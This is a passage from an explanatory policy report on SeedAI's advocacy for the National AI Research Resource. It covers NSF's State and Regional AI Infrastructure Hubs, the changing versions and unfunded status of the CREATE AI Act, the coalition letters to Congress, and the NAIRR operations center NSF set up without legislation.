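The claim about national competitiveness depends on what the country is competing at. More regional sites won't do much to help American companies train the most powerful models, since those companies already have far more computing power than the NAIRR would, but the sites could help more people put AI to good use. On Tech'ed Up, Carson compared this to China, where a generation whose first computer was a phone became a new class of participants in the economy. According to Frazier, Hunt's team found that regions where AI knowledge had spread further also adopted AI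 and innovated faster. That fits Carson's view, though successful regions may simply attract both the knowledge and the innovation.

Carson's claim about better policy has the least evidence. People who have tested an AI system in a local clinic could plausibly notice problems that a committee in Washington would miss, but so far the support for this is mostly his own experience of learning from the people he met.

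### NSF's regional hubs

The federal government is now trying its own regional approach. On July 31, 2026, NSF invited proposals for its $100 million State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs program, citing highly uneven access to AI infrastructure across the country. NSF traces the program to a July 2026 White House science report and doesn't mention SeedAI. The closest link to SeedAI is the University of Florida partnership that inspired Carson, which NVIDIA expects the hubs to resemble.

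A hub is a coalition of colleges and universities in one or more states, working with state and local governments, research institutions, charities and companies. NSF will make up to 10 awards at first, with no more than one per state or region. An institution can take part in only one proposal. If two proposals name the same college, NSF will review only the first to arrive, according to *NSF 26-513*, West Virginia University's notice to its researchers. The rule pushes neighboring universities to work together, but a small college has to pick its coalition carefully.

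NSF's money pays for coordination, technical staff, and training for faculty and other educators, which deals well with the objection that chips are useless without people. UW–Madison's *NSF State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs funding opportunity* (2026) explains that the hubs must raise the money for new computing resources themselves. NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Dell are among the companies that intend to support participants. Still, a state with a generous legislature and rich donors can build a much better hub than a poor state can, which is a serious weakness in a program meant to even out access. Ten equal awards would come to $10 million each, far less than the private gift that started the Florida project.

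Well-staffed universities had an advantage here too. The first proposals were due on November 4, 2026, about three months after the announcement. The University of South Carolina's *NSF 26-513 NSF State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs* lists an internal deadline of August 14, only two weeks after the announcement, and the university volunteered to lead a hub. At UW–Madison, the director of the Data Science Institute, an associate dean and a chief technology officer ran the effort. A community college could hardly match that staffing, although it could join a larger university's coalition.

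Coalitions that weren't ready can apply in a later round. NSF's *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026) sets the next deadline for November 3, 2027, and another for the first Wednesday of every November after that.

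## Who has campaigned with SeedAI for the CREATE AI Act, and how far has it come?

The executive branch created the pilot and the hubs, and it could end them. The CREATE AI Act (Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence) would put the NAIRR itself into law. SeedAI has supported the bill since 2023, usually alongside technology trade associations. Committees in both chambers have approved the bill, but it has not become law.

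### What the bill would set up

Democratic Senators Martin Heinrich and Cory Booker and Republican Senators Todd Young and Mike Rounds introduced the first Senate version on July 27, 2023. Its text closely follows the Task Force's plan. The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2024) includes both that text and a committee's later rewrite.

A steering subcommittee of agency officials, chaired by the head of the White House science office, would set the direction. It would approve the operating plan, request the budget, help choose the Operating Entity and review the NAIRR's performance at least once a year. A program office at NSF, with at least three full-time employees, would hire the Operating Entity and supervise it day to day. NSF would have one year to establish the NAIRR.

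The eligible users are largely those in the Task Force's plan, though the bill doesn't name state, local or tribal agencies. Small businesses would again need to have received federal money first. Both 2026 texts keep this condition, so SeedAI hasn't won the easier route for startups that it requested in 2022. NSF and the White House could admit other kinds of organization later, and a startup without a grant would depend on their doing so.

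The 2023 text also has a long list of what the NAIRR must offer, including commercial cloud computing, curated datasets, training and a catalog of testbeds. The list includes two items that resemble Carson's requests, a set of standards to help data collections work together and a software interface that gives researchers structured access to AI models. But the list applies only "subject to the availability of appropriations", so NSF could offer less if Congress gave it less money. A separate rule would have reserved "a significant percentage" of the computing for projects on subjects such as safety, security, privacy and ethics.

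Later versions of the bill contain less. In 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee removed the steering subcommittee and the reserved share. The 2025 House version included the subcommittee, according to MeriTalk's *House Members Take Another Swing at CREATE AI Act*, but both 2026 versions omit it. They also replace the detailed list of resources with a short one: computing, data, software, models, testbeds and educational material.

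The two 2026 texts differ on whether NSF has to act. The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act*, which the same four senators introduced, requires NSF to establish the NAIRR within a year and to run it through a program office. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) requires a NAIRR only if NSF's director finds that the pilot was successful. It includes no deadline or program office. NSF already praises the pilot, so the condition looks easy to meet, but a director who wanted to drop the NAIRR could withhold the finding.

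The House text also bars any organization that operates in a "foreign country of concern", a legal category that includes China. A literal reading might exclude an American university with a campus there, such as New York University. The Senate text more narrowly excludes people who work for certain foreign governments.

| Version | White House steering body | NSF program office | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
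| Senate, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No sum; NAIRR may take donated resources |
| Senate committee, 2024 | No | Yes | No sum; NAIRR may take donated resources |
| House, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No sum; new section on donations |
| Senate, 2026 | No | Yes | No sum; donations and user fees |
| House committee, 2026 | No | No | No sum; NSF must seek donations and may charge fees |

### A bill without a budget

Carson asked the Senate for the full $2.6 billion upfront, SeedAI's main financial request, but no version of the bill in the table authorizes any amount.

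The 2025 House bill, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Don Beyer, relies on donations instead of new federal money. The Computing Research Association's post *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* explains that a new section lets the NAIRR accept donations from companies and federal agencies. The sponsors said this would avoid "a massive new federal expenditure".

That description is only partly right. The 2023 Senate text also specified no funding amount, and it already directed the program office to arrange for donated resources. The 2025 section permits donations but, as CRA describes it, doesn't forbid Congress from appropriating money as well. The bigger change was that the sponsors now presented the lack of new spending as an advantage.

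CRA worried that if Congress passed the law but provided no money, NSF would have to take funds from its other programs to run the NAIRR. Private donations probably wouldn't fill the gap. This is a strong objection to the 2026 Senate text, which requires NSF to act within a year whether or not it gets more money. The "if" in the House text lets NSF avoid that obligation but gives researchers a weaker guarantee.

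The CREATE AI Act does not specify an amount for the NAIRR. Yet on the day the House Science Committee approved it, the committee also approved a bill for the Commerce Department's AI testing center that included $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032. Members debated that amount, and Obernolte proposed $100 million but withdrew his amendment, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The NAIRR needs far more expensive equipment than the testing center.

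Senators have proposed only one specific sum. Senator Martin Heinrich put $30 million for the NAIRR into the Senate's spending bill for fiscal 2025, according to his office's *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*. That is about 7% of the average yearly budget the Task Force recommended, and the bill didn't become law.

SeedAI probably made a sensible compromise in endorsing the bill anyway. A bill that commits no money is easier to pass, and once the NAIRR is in law, its supporters can ask for funding each year. But relying on yearly requests creates the uncertainty that Carson wanted to avoid. The lack of committed money also makes the bill's bipartisan support less impressive, because a member can vote for the NAIRR without agreeing to pay for it.

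### The letters SeedAI signed

SeedAI signed three joint letters to Congress about the NAIRR. SeedAI and 13 other organizations sent the first on July 19, 2023, eight days before the Senate bill was introduced. They asked the chairs and senior minority members of the House Science and Senate Commerce committees to authorize the NAIRR before that Congress ended. The other signatories included the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's technology center, the Federation of American Scientists, the engineers' group IEEE-USA and several associations of technology companies.

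The second letter, sent on November 15, 2023, with 13 signatories, asked House members to cosponsor the House bill. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, and the Kapor Center, which works on racial equity in technology, were new signatories.

By September 26, 2024, both committees had approved the bill, and the House version had 67 cosponsors. SeedAI and 13 other groups now asked Speaker Mike Johnson and Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries to pass it alone or as part of any bill Congress had to pass that year. *The Legislation Codifies the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, by TechNet, a technology trade association that signed all three letters, lists the bill's House sponsors as Anna Eshoo, Michael McCaul, Beyer and Obernolte. SeedAI already knew Eshoo and McCaul from its AI Across America forums, but that doesn't show that it shaped the bill's text.

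In all three letters, the signatories first argue that computing and data cost too much for startups, small public universities and community colleges. They then warn that China is investing heavily, so the United States needs more people working on AI. In the 2024 letter, they also promise to "spread innovation beyond Silicon Valley", which is similar to SeedAI's own argument.

The figures on China don't support the warning very well. In 2023, the groups cited a forecast that China would spend $27 billion a year on AI by 2026. The 2024 letter put the figure at more than $38 billion by 2027, which it described as nearly 10% of the world's total. That share alone doesn't suggest that the United States is falling behind, though China could still be a serious rival, especially if its costs are lower. The letters also don't explain how much a shared research computer would help against China's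 largest companies.

The three letters focus on passing the law, and none includes a request for a specific amount of money. This isn't surprising for a coalition whose members had to agree on every sentence. SeedAI therefore made its most ambitious request, for $2.6 billion, alone, and its partners did not endorse it in these letters.

### The companies and universities

Some of the best-known supporters wrote separate letters that SeedAI did not sign. On the same day as SeedAI's first letter, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and 15 universities and university systems wrote to the leaders of both chambers, asking Congress to establish the NAIRR and provide "the necessary investments".

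A much larger group wrote a letter on November 18, 2024, when little time was left to pass the bill. Semafor's *A plan to democratize access to powerful AI tools* reports 77 signatories, from large technology companies to universities in Indiana, Louisiana and Texas. They asked Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year and to fund it, and called passage "just one step". Russell Wald, the executive director of Stanford HAI, was meanwhile in Washington arguing that the program was essential to national security.

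These letters were more direct about money than SeedAI's joint letters. The signatories also had more to gain, since the universities would use the NAIRR and several of the companies could sell it computing time. Many were already taking part in the pilot, and a company might prefer a program that doesn't rely on free credits every year. Their support therefore isn't independent evidence that the NAIRR is worth its cost, though that doesn't make their argument wrong.

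Heinrich's office credits the National Security Commission on AI with recommending the NAIRR and says Stanford HAI "significantly advanced the concept". The office lists SeedAI only as a supporter of the bill. SeedAI joined a campaign that larger institutions had already started.

### SeedAI's work with community colleges

Dozens of universities signed the November 2024 letter, but no community colleges did, although community colleges train many of the students SeedAI most wants to reach. In his 2023 Senate comments, Carson listed among SeedAI's activities "creating a National AI Community College Consortium" with Houston Community College, Miami Dade College and Maricopa County Community Colleges in Arizona.

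The same three institutions later received $2.8 million from NSF to create the National Applied Artificial Intelligence Consortium, as Miami Dade College (2024) announced on August 5. The consortium trains teachers, shares course materials, mentors colleges that want to start AI programs, and asks employers what skills they need from graduates of two-year programs.

SeedAI's role in the consortium is hard to establish. Miami Dade College's *Consortium Overview* lists SeedAI as one of several industry partners, alongside Intel, Microsoft, Dell and Amazon's cloud division. All the leaders it lists come from the three colleges. The college's *National Applied Artificial Intelligence Consortium* page names six partners "among others", but not SeedAI. SeedAI may have helped bring the colleges together in 2023, since the members match exactly. But neither page lists it as a founder, and the colleges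 clearly run the consortium now.

The National Applied AI Consortium reports reaching 31,000 students in its first year and receiving $2 million from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. "Reaching" could mean anything from a full degree program to a single lesson by a teacher who attended a workshop, so the figure doesn't show how many students learned to build something. Even if the results are good, most of the credit belongs to the colleges and NSF. The consortium provides courses and teacher training, not computing power, so it helps with the shortage of local expertise but doesn't replace the NAIRR.

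### From committee to committee

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the first bill on July 31, 2024, and the House Science Committee approved its version on September 11. The Senate committee formally sent its rewritten text to the full Senate on December 17, which left about two weeks for a vote. Neither chamber passed the bill, and it died when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025.

Obernolte and Beyer reintroduced the CREATE AI Act in the House in March 2025. CRA thought at the time that the bill had bipartisan support but would have to be part of a larger package to advance. The Senate sponsors didn't reintroduce it until April 29, 2026.

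*Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026) lists SeedAI as a supporter, along with TechNet, Indiana University, the consulting company Cognizant and others. Carson says in the announcement that the NAIRR would help remove bottlenecks in computing, data and tools for "startups, and established businesses alike". The Senate text is narrower. Large companies don't qualify as users, and startups without federal funding qualify only if NSF and the White House make an exception.

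Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, supported the bill for a different reason. He said it would help scientists evaluate AI models independently and study how to keep people from losing control of them. Carson described similar safety uses in 2023. The current texts could allow such work, but they no longer reserve computing time for it.

The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 on June 25, 2026. According to Roll Call, Obernolte mainly argued that without shared resources, advanced AI research might happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies. The committee's page *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists three endorsers: SeedAI, IEEE-USA and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, also backed the bill. In MacKenzie's *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee*, the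 group says that passage would "finally give" researchers the tools they need. That claim is too strong, because the bill doesn't buy any computers.

Obernolte has a second way to get the NAIRR into law. He and Democrat Lori Trahan have drafted a broad AI framework that would establish the NAIRR and the Commerce Department's testing center, set safety rules for the most advanced models and monitor AI's effects on workers. It would also override many state AI laws, for three years according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). Being part of a large package might help the NAIRR pass, as CRA suggested. But it would tie an uncontroversial program to the override of state laws, one of the most disputed questions in AI policy, and a member who likes the NAIRR could reasonably oppose the whole package to protect those laws.

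In September, McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but saw no fast path to a law. Later that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections concerned electricity costs.

No report of a vote by the full House or Senate on the CREATE AI Act had appeared by early December 2026. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027. To become law before then, the bill would have to pass both chambers, which would first need to agree on whether to require NSF to create the NAIRR or only allow it to. That is very unlikely unless leaders attach the bill to a larger one. If it doesn't become law in time, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

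### What NSF has built without the law

NSF went ahead without waiting for Congress. On September 2, 2025, it posted its call for an organization to run the NAIRR, with proposals due on February 4, 2026, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). The call led to the operations center that NSF announced in September 2026.

NSF's announcement gives no dollar figure. Bruch reports $35 million, which a Boston University summary lists as the most NSF's call allowed.

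The center will do much of what the bill assigns to an Operating Entity. It will handle coordination and training, combine data and models with the computers, and take over suitable functions from the pilot. The Texas Advanced Computing Center, one of its two operators, will build the portal on software it already uses for its other systems. A user forum will collect complaints and suggestions. The center will also work with the regional hubs and with two NSF programs that improve access to scientific data. NSF has a NAIRR program office to oversee the award, so the office that the Senate bill would create largely exists already.

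The 2026 bills would thus change less than the 2023 bill would have, but would still be useful. The Senate text would legally require NSF to maintain the NAIRR, so a new director couldn't end it simply because priorities had changed. The House text would explicitly allow other agencies to contribute money or equipment. The Energy Department, which owns some of the government's largest supercomputers, would have to support the NAIRR "as practicable and appropriate", wording that would let it do little.

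Both texts would let the NAIRR charge fees and keep the money, as long as it also offered a free tier. Fees could pay for some extra capacity, but the researchers with the least computing power usually have the least money too. Both texts would require public annual reports, which could show who gets the computing time, but neither specifically requires that information.
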